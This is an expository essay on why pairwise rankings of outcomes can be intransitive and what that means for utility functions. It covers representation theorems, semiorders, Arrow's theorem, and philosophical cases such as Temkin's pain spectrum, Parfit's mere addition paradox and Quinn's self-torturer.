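# Why direct rankings of outcomes can fail to be transitive, and what this means for utility functions

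## From a ranking of outcomes to a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, computer scientists use them to describe what an artificial agent aims at, and moral philosophers use similar functions to compare how good different states of the world are. In each field, the numbers summarise many simpler judgements, each comparing two outcomes.

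A utility function cannot always represent a person's comparisons of outcomes. Someone can judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and no three numbers fit those judgements. To get a utility function, the person has to give up at least one judgement that seemed right. Some philosophers accept that such a cycle of betterness is possible. Others hold that it is not, so at least one of the judgements is mistaken. A third group holds that some pairs of outcomes have no exact ranking.

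### Outcomes, preference and betterness

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. If a person cares how she got a prize, the outcome includes how she got it. A sure outcome, sometimes called a deterministic outcome, is certain to follow if the agent chooses it. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B.

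In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe an agent's preferences as her answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of outcomes x and y, she ticks one of three boxes: she prefers x, she prefers y, or she regards them as equally desirable. The first two answers express strict preference, and the third expresses indifference. Outcome x is "at least as good as" y if she prefers x or is indifferent between them.

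Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, an agent either prefers one or finds the two equal. This rules out preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap when she neither prefers one outcome nor finds the two equal, so that even a small improvement to one of them would not settle her choice.

Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If the ranking is also complete, strict preference is transitive too. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every cycle violates transitivity, but a ranking can be non-transitive without a cycle. One of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises describes an agent who notices only differences in value greater than 1. If three outcomes have values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, she is indifferent between each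 adjacent pair but prefers the top outcome to the bottom one, which violates transitivity.

Preference is an agent's attitude to a pair of outcomes. Betterness concerns whether one outcome is in fact better than the other, all things considered. A person can have cyclic preferences, and a psychologist can record them by asking her, but whether she is being irrational is an open question. A questionnaire cannot settle whether betterness itself can be cyclic. The mathematics below applies to both preference and betterness, because "at least as good as" can express either an attitude or a fact.

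### The representation theorem for finitely many outcomes

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. For each outcome x, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. Then u is a utility function, because x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let x be at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as every outcome that y is at least as good as. So everything that counts towards u(y) counts towards u(x), and u(x) ≥ u(y).
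2. Let x be strictly better than y. Then x counts towards its own score but not towards the score of y, because y is not at least as good as x. So u(x) > u(y).
3. Let u(x) ≥ u(y). Then y cannot be strictly better than x, since by step 2 that would make u(y) the larger number. By completeness, x is at least as good as y.

Suppose there are four outcomes, where *a* ranks above *b*, *b* ranks equal to *c*, and both *b* and *c* rank above *d*. The count scores *d* at 1, *b* and *c* at 3, and *a* at 4. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the theorem by a different construction. They remove the worst outcomes and score them 1, then remove the worst of those that remain and score them 2, and so on. Here, *d* scores 1, *b* and *c* score 2, and *a* scores 3. Both sets of numbers represent the ranking equally well.

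Completeness and transitivity are necessary as well as sufficient. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any ranking that comes from numbers is complete and transitive. A cycle therefore has no utility function, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) larger than itself. The counting formula gives every outcome in the cycle a score of 2, since A is at least as good as A and B, B as B and C, and C as C and A. These equal scores don't represent the agent's preferences, which are strict between each pair of outcomes.

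Nurmi points out in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that whichever outcome the agent picks from the cycle, she prefers another one to it. If she prefers a fourth outcome D to all three, she can choose D. But there is still no utility function on the four outcomes, because each of the numbers for A, B and C would have to be higher than one of the other two, which is impossible.

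### How demanding consistency is

If the questionnaire forbids indifference, comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions with two possible answers each, so there are 8 ways to fill it in. Six of these give the six possible rankings of A, B and C. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. A respondent who tossed a fair coin for every answer would therefore produce a ranking with probability 3/4.

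That proportion falls sharply as the number of outcomes grows. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n outcomes, so there are 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 ways to answer. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* gives this formula as the number of "tournaments" on n labelled points. A tournament is a diagram with an arrow between every two points, like the results of a round-robin contest without draws. Only n! of these patterns (n × (n−1) × … × 1) are rankings, one for each order of the outcomes.

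| Outcomes | Questions | Ways to answer | Rankings | Share that are rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about one in ten million |

Real judgements are not random, so the table shows how unlikely consistency is by chance, not how often people are inconsistent. Even animals can be far more consistent than coin tosses. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* cites an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two at a time. Their choices formed a single ranking of all ten strains.

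People's direct comparisons of outcomes often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, in 36 questions, with indifference allowed. Only 15% of roughly 1,300 respondents never violated transitivity. But the answers still mostly fit a ranking, with occasional slips. The median respondent violated transitivity in just 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages, whereas someone who picked among the three answers at random would do so in about 44.

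*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) warns against using the random benchmark as a test, in which preferences count as transitive so long as cyclic answers are no more common than chance would make them. With ten or more options, almost every random pattern contains a cycle, so a respondent who answered at random would pass.

### When transitivity is not enough

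The counting formula fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, because an outcome may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the outcomes can still be listed as first, second, third and so on, we can add up weights instead of counting. In *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, Voorneveld and Weibull (2016) give the first outcome a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. They let u(x) be the total weight of the outcomes that x is at least as good as. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score is finite, and the three steps of the proof still hold.

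Some sets are too large to list, and for these a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. The standard example is the lexicographic ordering, which ranks points as a dictionary orders words. Suppose the points are all pairs (p, q) with both coordinates between 0 and 1. The point with the larger p is better, however small the difference, and q matters only when the p values are equal. This ordering is complete and transitive, but no numerical function represents it. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this example in 1954 in a chapter of *Decision Processes*, and Suppes (1955) singles it out in a review of the volume.

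Osborne and Rubinstein start the proof by supposing that some u represents the ordering. For each value of p, the point (p, 1) is better than (p, 0), so there is a gap on the number line between u(p, 0) and u(p, 1). The gaps for different values of p cannot overlap, because every point with the larger p is better than every point with the smaller one. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each value of p has its own fraction. But one can list all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that one cannot list all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for each value of p to have its own, so u does not exist.

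A preference that puts one consideration strictly before another can still have a utility function when the number of outcomes is finite. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, as far left as possible. With 40 rows and 50 columns, her utility for a seat is 50 times the row number, minus the column number, plus 1, which runs from 1 to 2,000. Debreu's example has no utility function because the first coordinate takes a continuum of values. The second needs only two, since the proof uses only 0 and 1. Voorneveld and Weibull show that the exact extra condition for a utility function to exist is that there is a listable set of outcomes such that, whenever x is better than y, the set contains an outcome a no better than x and an outcome b no worse than y, with a better than b. In the lexicographic ordering, each value of the first coordinate,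 p, would need its own two outcomes in the set, and there are too many values of p to list.

Debreu's example and a cycle therefore lack a real-valued utility function for very different reasons. Debreu's lexicographic ordering of the plane is transitive, but the real numbers cannot represent it. Rizza shows that it does have utility functions if their values need not be real numbers. A cycle cannot be represented on any scale that runs from lower to higher, because A would have to be higher than itself.

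### What lotteries add

If an agent ranks A above B and B above C, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Any other scores that preserve the order would also work. A utility function of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among lotteries determine how far apart outcomes are in utility. In its section *Preferences and Utility*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a version of their construction that assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and facing a lottery with chance p of the best and 1−p of the worst.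 If A is the best outcome, C is the worst, and an agent is indifferent between B and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of C, then u(B) is 0.9, and the step from C up to B is nine times the step from B up to A. Another agent with the same order might be indifferent at a 20% chance of A. This utility is cardinal, meaning that the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature, but the ratios between differences are fixed.

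This takes more assumptions. The textbook adds four about risk, for instance that an agent prefers a larger chance of the better outcome. Many of the best-known objections to utility theory concern behaviour under risk. In the economist Maurice Allais's experiments of the 1950s, for example, people's choices between gambles contradicted the theory. Nurmi points out that those results do not directly test completeness or transitivity.

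Cycles can arise even when nothing is uncertain, for instance when an agent weighs several criteria against each other. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 1, so a cycle among sure outcomes is also a cycle among lotteries, and no assumption about risk can remove it. The construction of the utility function needs a best and a worst outcome, and a cycle among A, B and C has neither. The textbook defends transitivity separately with the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

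### Inconsistent judgements and unwelcome verdicts

For utility functions, a set of judgements is inconsistent if no single ranking agrees with all of them. A cycle is inconsistent in this sense, but it is not logically contradictory, because each judgement concerns a different pair and someone who rejects transitivity can accept them all.

Reversing any one of the three judgements in the cycle is enough to restore consistency. For example, reversing the one that puts C over A leaves the ranking A, B, C. Sometimes a person gives up nothing by doing this. A quarter of the respondents to the holiday questionnaire gave intransitive rankings of three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people who learn of such slips tend to be embarrassed and change their answers.

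In the cases philosophers disagree about, the person rechecks each comparison and still stands by it. She can make her judgements consistent only by accepting that A is better than C, even though C still seems better to her. Someone who scores every outcome by a formula may face the same discomfort without ever having had a cycle, because the scores guarantee a ranking but may still put A above C when C seems better. So having a utility function is no evidence that its rankings are right. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* argues that theorists seem to have imposed requirements such as transitivity because they wanted to use certain kinds of mathematics, not because they had observed agents who met them. That suspicion does not show that transitivity is false, but its defenders need a better reason for overturning a judgement than the convenience of having a utility function.

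## How pairwise comparisons produce cycles

A person can apply one sensible rule correctly to every pair of outcomes and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when she compares outcomes feature by feature instead of judging each one as a whole, even if they have only two features.

### A majority of criteria

In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi imagines someone comparing three universities on publications, teaching and external impact, such as media visibility. The table ranks the universities on each criterion.

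| University | Publications | Teaching | External impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

She thinks the criteria matter about equally, so she prefers whichever of two universities is ahead on more of them. A beats B on publications and impact, B beats C on publications and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, and she can defend each one by pointing to two of the three criteria.

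The same table illustrates the voting paradox of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the columns represent three voters, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each voter has a consistent ranking. In Nurmi's example, one person's criteria take the place of the voters. Nurmi traces this reading to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), which uses theoretical arguments and an experiment to claim that in many economic situations no utility function describes individuals' preferences even approximately.

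The majority rule alone gives limited support to such a broad claim. Each criterion can rank three universities in 6 ways, so three criteria give 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. However, the criteria do not need equal weights to produce a cycle. With weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, any two criteria still outweigh the third, so every comparison comes out the same. The cycle disappears if one criterion has more than half the weight, because that criterion then determines every comparison.

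### Thresholds of perception

Preferences can also be non-transitive because people cannot notice very small differences. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. His example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, involves a man who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. He is indifferent between each cup and the next because he cannot taste the difference. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

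Luce called a preference with this structure a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that a strict preference over finitely many outcomes is a semiorder exactly when we can assign each outcome x a score u(x), and choose a fixed threshold δ, so that the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. Osborne and Rubinstein's agent, who notices only differences in value greater than 1, is an example with δ = 1. Luce's version lets the threshold vary with the level of utility.

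Suzuki lists the three conditions that define a semiorder:

1. The agent prefers no outcome to itself.
2. If she prefers w to x and y to z, then she prefers w to z or y to x.
3. If she prefers w to x and x to y, then for any outcome z she prefers w to z or z to y.

The conditions follow from the scores. In condition 2, whichever of w and y has the higher score is more than one threshold above both x and z. In condition 3, w is more than two thresholds above y, so z cannot be within one threshold of both.

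Strict preference in a semiorder is still transitive. If u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, then u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, so the agent prefers x to z. A semiorder therefore has no cycles, and any finite set of outcomes includes at least one that she ranks below no other.

A tie-break can turn a semiorder into a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

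| Pair | Can she taste the difference? | Preference by taste alone | Preference with the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one lump) and B (two lumps) | No | Indifferent | A |
| B (two lumps) and C (three lumps) | No | Indifferent | B |
| A (one lump) and C (three lumps) | Yes | C | C |

Her preferences based on taste alone form a semiorder: she prefers C to A, and B is tied with both. The tie-break turns the two ties into strict preferences, so she now prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

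Gustafsson points out that she can tell A from B by comparing each cup with C, because one lump tastes noticeably different from three but two lumps do not. This may not change what she prefers, however. If she cares only about the sweetness she can taste as she drinks, learning that B is slightly sweeter gives her no reason to accept the extra sugar.

### The lexicographic semiorder

The coffee drinker chooses by taste when the difference in taste is large enough and otherwise by sugar intake. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person following it chooses by the more important feature if the outcomes differ on that feature by more than a threshold, and otherwise by the other feature.

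Without the threshold, this is the lexicographic ordering from Debreu's example, which is transitive. Davies (2007) reports in the lecture notes *Decision Behavior* that critics object to this ordering because it gives infinite weight to infinitesimal differences. Ignoring differences below a threshold answers the objection but can make the preference cyclic.

A threshold can be reasonable. Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap exceeds 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. A gap of 2 points may well be measurement error, so it seems sensible to ignore it. But two such gaps add up to 4 points, which the employer does not ignore.

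Gustafsson's main example has the same structure. In 1955, a university dean has three contracts on his desk for a new professor.

| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Suppose the professor takes the higher salary if the gap exceeds $500, and otherwise takes the higher rank. A pays $500 less than B, so he prefers A for its rank. B pays $500 less than C, so he prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, so he prefers C to A. Each preference sounds reasonable, because he gives up salary for rank only when the salary difference is small.

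The cycle occurs only if his threshold is at least $500 but less than $1,000. If it is below $500, salary decides every comparison and he ranks the contracts C, B, A. If it is $1,000 or more, rank decides every comparison and he ranks them A, B, C. If the higher rank always came with the higher salary, no threshold could produce a cycle, because both features would favour the same contract.

### Weights that depend on the pair

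The professor considers rank when he compares A with B or B with C, but it doesn't affect his choice between A and C. The coffee drinker treats her sugar intake the same way.

In the university example, each criterion counts for one vote, however many places separate the two universities being compared. B gets one vote for being two places ahead of A in teaching, and also gets one vote for being only one place ahead of C. A place in teaching is therefore worth half as much when B is compared with A as when B is compared with C.

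All three cycles arise because the weight an agent gives a feature depends on which pair the agent is comparing. Nurmi similarly argues that the reasons for preferring A to B may differ from the reasons for preferring B to C, so the agent need not prefer A to C.

To show exactly when pairwise comparisons produce cycles, Tversky contrasts two ways of choosing between outcomes with several features. In the additive model, the agent values each outcome on each feature, adds up the values, and prefers the outcome with the higher total. Her preferences are transitive because each outcome has a single number. In the additive difference model, she takes the difference between the two outcomes on each feature, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a "difference function", and adds up the results. She prefers the first outcome if the sum is positive.

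Tversky proves that, with three or more features, the additive difference model guarantees transitivity only if every difference function is linear, meaning that twice the difference always counts twice as much. The model then gives the same preferences as the additive one. With two features, the functions may be curved but must be identical up to a change of unit. With one feature, transitivity always holds. The theorem covers continuous functions that increase with the difference. A lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case, in which one function is flat up to the threshold. The majority rule is another, in which every lead counts as 1 and every deficit as −1.

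The choice of these functions matters a great deal in the university example. Each university gets 3 points for first place on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third. The table lists the leads on publications, teaching and impact, in that order. The last column squares each lead but keeps its sign, so that large leads count disproportionately.

| Pair | Leads of the first over the second | Majority prefers | Sum of leads | Sum of squared leads |
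|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1, −2, +1 | A | 0 (equal) | −2 (prefers B) |
| B and C | +1, +1, −2 | B | 0 (equal) | −2 (prefers C) |
| C and A | −2, +1, +1 | C | 0 (equal) | −2 (prefers A) |

The majority rule produces one cycle, and squaring the leads produces the opposite one. Adding the leads without squaring them makes the universities equal. When the leads are squared, every lead on every criterion still affects the result. So, as Tversky stresses, transitivity can fail even when an agent uses all the information about both outcomes.

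Comparing differences also has practical advantages, which may explain why people do it. Tversky notes that it is easier to judge how far two job candidates differ in intelligence than to judge what one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability are worth together. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that the differences in style and location cancel out, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money. She could not simplify the problem this way if she valued each house separately.

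### Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which rules out cycles. The voters don't have to be people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), for example, applies the theorem to benchmarks, with performance metrics in place of voters. The theorem applies in the same way to the criteria of a single agent, so any method of combining them that avoids cycles must violate another of the conditions.

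Suppose there are at least three outcomes and at least two criteria, each of which gives a complete and transitive ranking. The conditions on a method for combining these rankings are:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking that is complete and transitive.
- If every criterion places x above y, so does the overall ranking (unanimity).
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how each criterion orders x and y (independence).
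- No single criterion always determines the overall ranking (no dictatorship).

Arrow showed that no method meets all five conditions. In the version of this result in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), only a dictatorship satisfies both unanimity and independence when there are more than two alternatives.

Independence connects the theorem to pairwise comparison. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains it as the requirement that one can work out the result one pair at a time. An agent who compares two outcomes by looking only at which is ahead on each criterion automatically meets this condition, so she must break one of the theorem's other conditions. Majority rule fails to guarantee a ranking, while lexicographic ordering guarantees one but makes the first criterion a dictator.

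Another option is to give up independence. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) includes Borda's method among those that use only ordinal information. One can apply it by adding up each outcome's places across the criteria, with the lowest total winning. In Nurmi's table, each university totals 6. Now suppose A overtakes C on impact, so that the order there becomes A, C, B. A and B are in the same order as before on every criterion, but A's total falls to 5 while B's stays at 6. A is now ahead of B only because it moved past C.

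*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) concludes that any method that meets Arrow's other conditions and yields a strict preference can produce non-transitive results. If the agent must prefer one outcome in every pair, the non-transitive results are cycles. If she may be indifferent, she can avoid cycles by preferring x to y only when x ranks higher on every criterion, and otherwise treating them as equal. Her strict preferences are then transitive, but her indifference may not be. For example, if one criterion orders three outcomes x, z, y and another orders them y, x, z, she prefers x to z but is indifferent between y and each of them. The drawback of this rule is that she is indifferent whenever even one criterion ranks a pair differently from the rest.

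Her criteria may also happen to rule out cycles. *Beyond Arrow* considers methods that need to work only for rankings with a certain structure, such as single-peaked ones. Rankings are single-peaked if she can arrange the outcomes in a line so that, on every criterion, they get better up to some point and worse after it. The middle outcome of any three is then never last on a criterion, so majority comparisons cannot produce a cycle if the number of criteria is odd. Nurmi's table lacks this structure because each university comes last on one criterion.

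Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use the order of the outcomes on each criterion. It does not rule out adding up scores, because scores also show how far apart the outcomes are. If the professor decides how many dollars each step in rank is worth to him, he can give each contract a total, and the totals always form a ranking. He cannot work out that dollar value just from knowing which contract is ahead on salary and which is ahead on rank.

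But using information about the size of the differences between outcomes does not by itself prevent cycles. In each of the three pairs of contracts, one contract has the higher rank and the other has the higher salary. A professor who used only this ordering, and treated every pair alike, would always choose the higher rank, always choose the higher salary, or always be indifferent, and none of these produces a cycle. The $500 rule produces a cycle because it depends on the size of the salary gap but does not set a fixed rate of exchange between salary and rank.

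## The view that betterness can run in a circle

The professor has cyclic preferences among his three contracts, but that does not settle whether each contract is actually better for him than the next. The philosophers Larry Temkin (*Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, 2014) and Stuart Rachels (*Hedonic Value*, 1998) argue that betterness itself may be cyclic. Their main example involves one person whose pain varies only in intensity and duration.

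### The pain spectrum

Temkin begins with two questions that he has put to lecture audiences for years. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is which of two very long lives would be better. One includes 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which does no lasting damage and which the person later forgets. The other includes 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter, more intense pain and the life without torture, however long the two lives last. His estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment, but neither answer is surprising.

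Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, sets out the argument as three claims:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. There is a spectrum of distinguishable unpleasant experiences, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time.

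Rachels gives a chain of 26 outcomes. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on. Z is 10^50 years of pain that is barely worse than being unconscious.

Claim 1 implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z. If betterness is transitive, then A is better than C, so it is better than D, and repeating this inference shows that A is better than Z. But claim 3 implies that Z is better than A, so the 26 outcomes form a cycle. Even someone who thinks only that Z is no worse than A has to reject either transitivity or one of the steps.

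This derivation works only if the chain reaches mild discomfort after finitely many steps. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that it might not, just as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100, mild discomfort has an intensity of 10, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining difference. The intensities are then 100, 91, 82.9, 75.6 and so on, and never reach 10. Carlson answers that claim 1 is just as plausible if every step is the same size, and 90 steps of 1 would lower the intensity from 100 to 10. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain.

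Nobody lives for 10^50 years, so Rachels also describes a chain that fits into one day. It starts with five minutes of an agonising migraine. Each later headache in the chain is somewhat milder, and they last 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, then 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The last is only slightly worse than being unconscious. Rachels stipulates that the rest of the day is neutral whichever headache the person has, and that dread of the pain to come makes no difference. He thinks each headache is worse than the one before, because it lasts about twice as long and is only somewhat milder. But most of the migraine sufferers he talked to would rather have the mildest headache all day than the worst one for five minutes. Because this chain goes from agony to almost no pain in only eight steps, the steps are larger than in the longer chain, and it is less obvious that each one makes things worse.

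Such chains resemble the sorites paradox, in which removing one hair never makes a man bald but removing all of them does. Rachels replies that every step in his chains makes a difference, whereas removing one hair does not.

A harder objection has two premises, that a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony, and that a long pain is exactly as bad as all its three-second parts together. A year contains about 10 million such parts. (Rachels says 10 billion, but the argument works with either number.) If both premises are true, ten trillion years of mild pain is worse than a year of agony, so Z is worse than A. Rachels accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the first premise, because he finds it too hard to judge by intuition and thinks the claims it conflicts with have independent support. Someone more confident in that premise could just as reasonably conclude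 that Z is worse.

Temkin used to conclude from such chains that betterness is non-transitive. He now says only that transitivity conflicts with two other claims he finds very hard to give up: that a slightly more intense pain can be better if it is much shorter, and that a severe, lasting pain can be worse than a trivial one of virtually any length. He describes deciding to give up one of these claims, finding that he can't bear to, and giving up another instead. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees that these beliefs conflict, but Temkin's examples mostly do not incline him to deny transitivity. Other critics reject one of the steps, and *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes the conflicting judgements to a mental shortcut based on similarity.

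### Two accounts of goodness

Temkin contrasts two accounts of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so one can score it by weighing up how much equality, freedom, happiness and so on it contains. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on what the outcome is compared with, so the same outcome can have different values in different comparisons.

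Like a utility function, the Internal Aspects View rules out cycles because a cycle would require A's score to be higher than itself. It also implies that a third outcome cannot affect how A compares with B. The Essentially Comparative View allows cycles because an outcome does not have a single score that holds in every comparison. The factors that make A better than B, and B better than C, may not be the ones that matter when comparing A with C.

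Temkin thinks this happens in the pain spectrum. When people compare neighbouring outcomes, they more or less multiply intensity by duration. If A is one year of pain at intensity 100 and B is a hundred years at intensity 96, the products are 100 and 9,600, so B is much worse. When they compare A with Z, they instead consider which pain would seriously damage a life. In the earlier examples of cycles, the weight an agent gave a feature depended on the pair she was comparing. Temkin proposes that the true value of outcomes can depend on the pair in the same way.

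Some philosophers, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is transitive by definition. Temkin replies that people may use the words that way, but that in a more important sense, A is better than B if, all things considered, there is most reason to rank A higher. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what value is like, which a definition cannot settle. Rachels compares the idea that all outcomes lie on a line from worse to better with the old idea that all events lie on a single line of time. Physicists gave up the second idea even though it may have seemed part of what "at the same time" means. The comparison suggests that a definition can turn out to be unsuitable, but physicists had a well-tested theory to put in its place, while Rachels has only judgements about pains.

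Outcomes can lack fixed scores without producing a cycle. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield describes a relation that ranks one object above another only if it is at least two inches taller, and leaves all other pairs unranked. This relation has no cycles, even though we can only tell where an object stands by comparing it with others. He then invents a relation that ranks objects by height if their heights differ by two inches or more, and otherwise by weight. This is a lexicographic semiorder like Tversky's, so it can produce cycles. Each comparison depends only on the height and weight of the two objects in it, so cycles can arise even when the other available options don't affect how two outcomes compare.

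In *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, Persson argues that betterness can be non-transitive even on the Internal Aspects View. Temkin replied that Persson's arguments did not change his mind.

### The mere addition case

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns populations of different sizes. In each of the following outcomes, everyone has a life worth living.

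| Outcome | Welfare of first million people | Welfare of second million people | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | They never exist | 100 million | 100 |
| A-plus | 100 | 50 | 150 million | 75 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 million | 80 |

A-plus seems no worse than A, because it only adds people with worthwhile lives and harms nobody. B seems better than A-plus, because it has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally. But many people think A is better than B, because the first million are worse off in B, and the second million would not miss their lives if they had never existed. These three judgements violate transitivity. Accepting that B is better than A restores transitivity here, but similar steps then lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than A.

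Temkin first used this case against transitivity in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987). The case becomes a strict cycle if the first million have 101 in A-plus instead of 100, perhaps because they can trade with the others. A-plus then seems better than A.

Temkin explains such judgements with what he calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, if people will exist whatever we choose, we should make them as well off as possible. For people whose existence depends on our choice, we need only avoid harming them, and we harm them only if they could have existed and been better off. The table applies this view to the version with 101, adding up the gains and losses of the people who count.

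| Comparison | Who exists in both outcomes | Change in their welfare | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to A-plus | First million | Gain of 1 each | A-plus |
| From A-plus to B | Both millions | First lose 21 each, second gain 30 each | B |
| From B to A | First million | Gain of 20 each | A |

Both groups exist in A-plus and in B, so the second million's gain of 30 counts when we compare those two outcomes, and it outweighs the first million's loss. The second million don't exist in A, so their welfare in B gives no reason to prefer B to A. Whose welfare counts therefore depends on which outcomes we compare, even though the welfare levels in each outcome stay the same.

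Temkin also argues that total welfare can be a poor guide to which outcome is better. He imagines a world in which one person spends the first day in Hell and then moves to Heaven forever. Two new people spend the second day in Hell before moving to Heaven, six more spend the third day in Hell, and so on. From the second day onwards, two-thirds of the people alive are always in Hell. A second world swaps Heaven and Hell. The second world is better on every day, but everyone in it spends eternity in Hell after one day in Heaven. Temkin thinks the first world is clearly better. The example supports considering how each person's life goes, but not the claim that merely possible people count for less.

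Temkin admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is implausible in some cases. One is Parfit's non-identity problem, in which a choice affects who will exist, so even a much worse future may harm nobody in particular. Giving up transitivity does not resolve all the puzzles about population size. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius proves impossibility theorems about the value of populations without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

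### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a cycle in which each step brings a reward. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each time he turns it up by one, he receives $10,000. As White (2017) explains, he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting up, which makes him richer. But at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

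Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he points out that one more bite gives us pleasure and doesn't make us look fatter, but very many bites do. He suggests that smoking and idleness may work the same way.

Unlike Rachels's sufferer, the self-torturer cannot feel the individual steps. This makes each step easier to accept but makes the case weaker evidence about betterness. If every setting felt exactly like the next, then settings 0 and 1,000 would also feel exactly alike, and they do not. Some steps must therefore make his experience worse without his noticing, and he may be wrong to think that those steps do him no harm.

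### Baumann's defence of cyclic preferences

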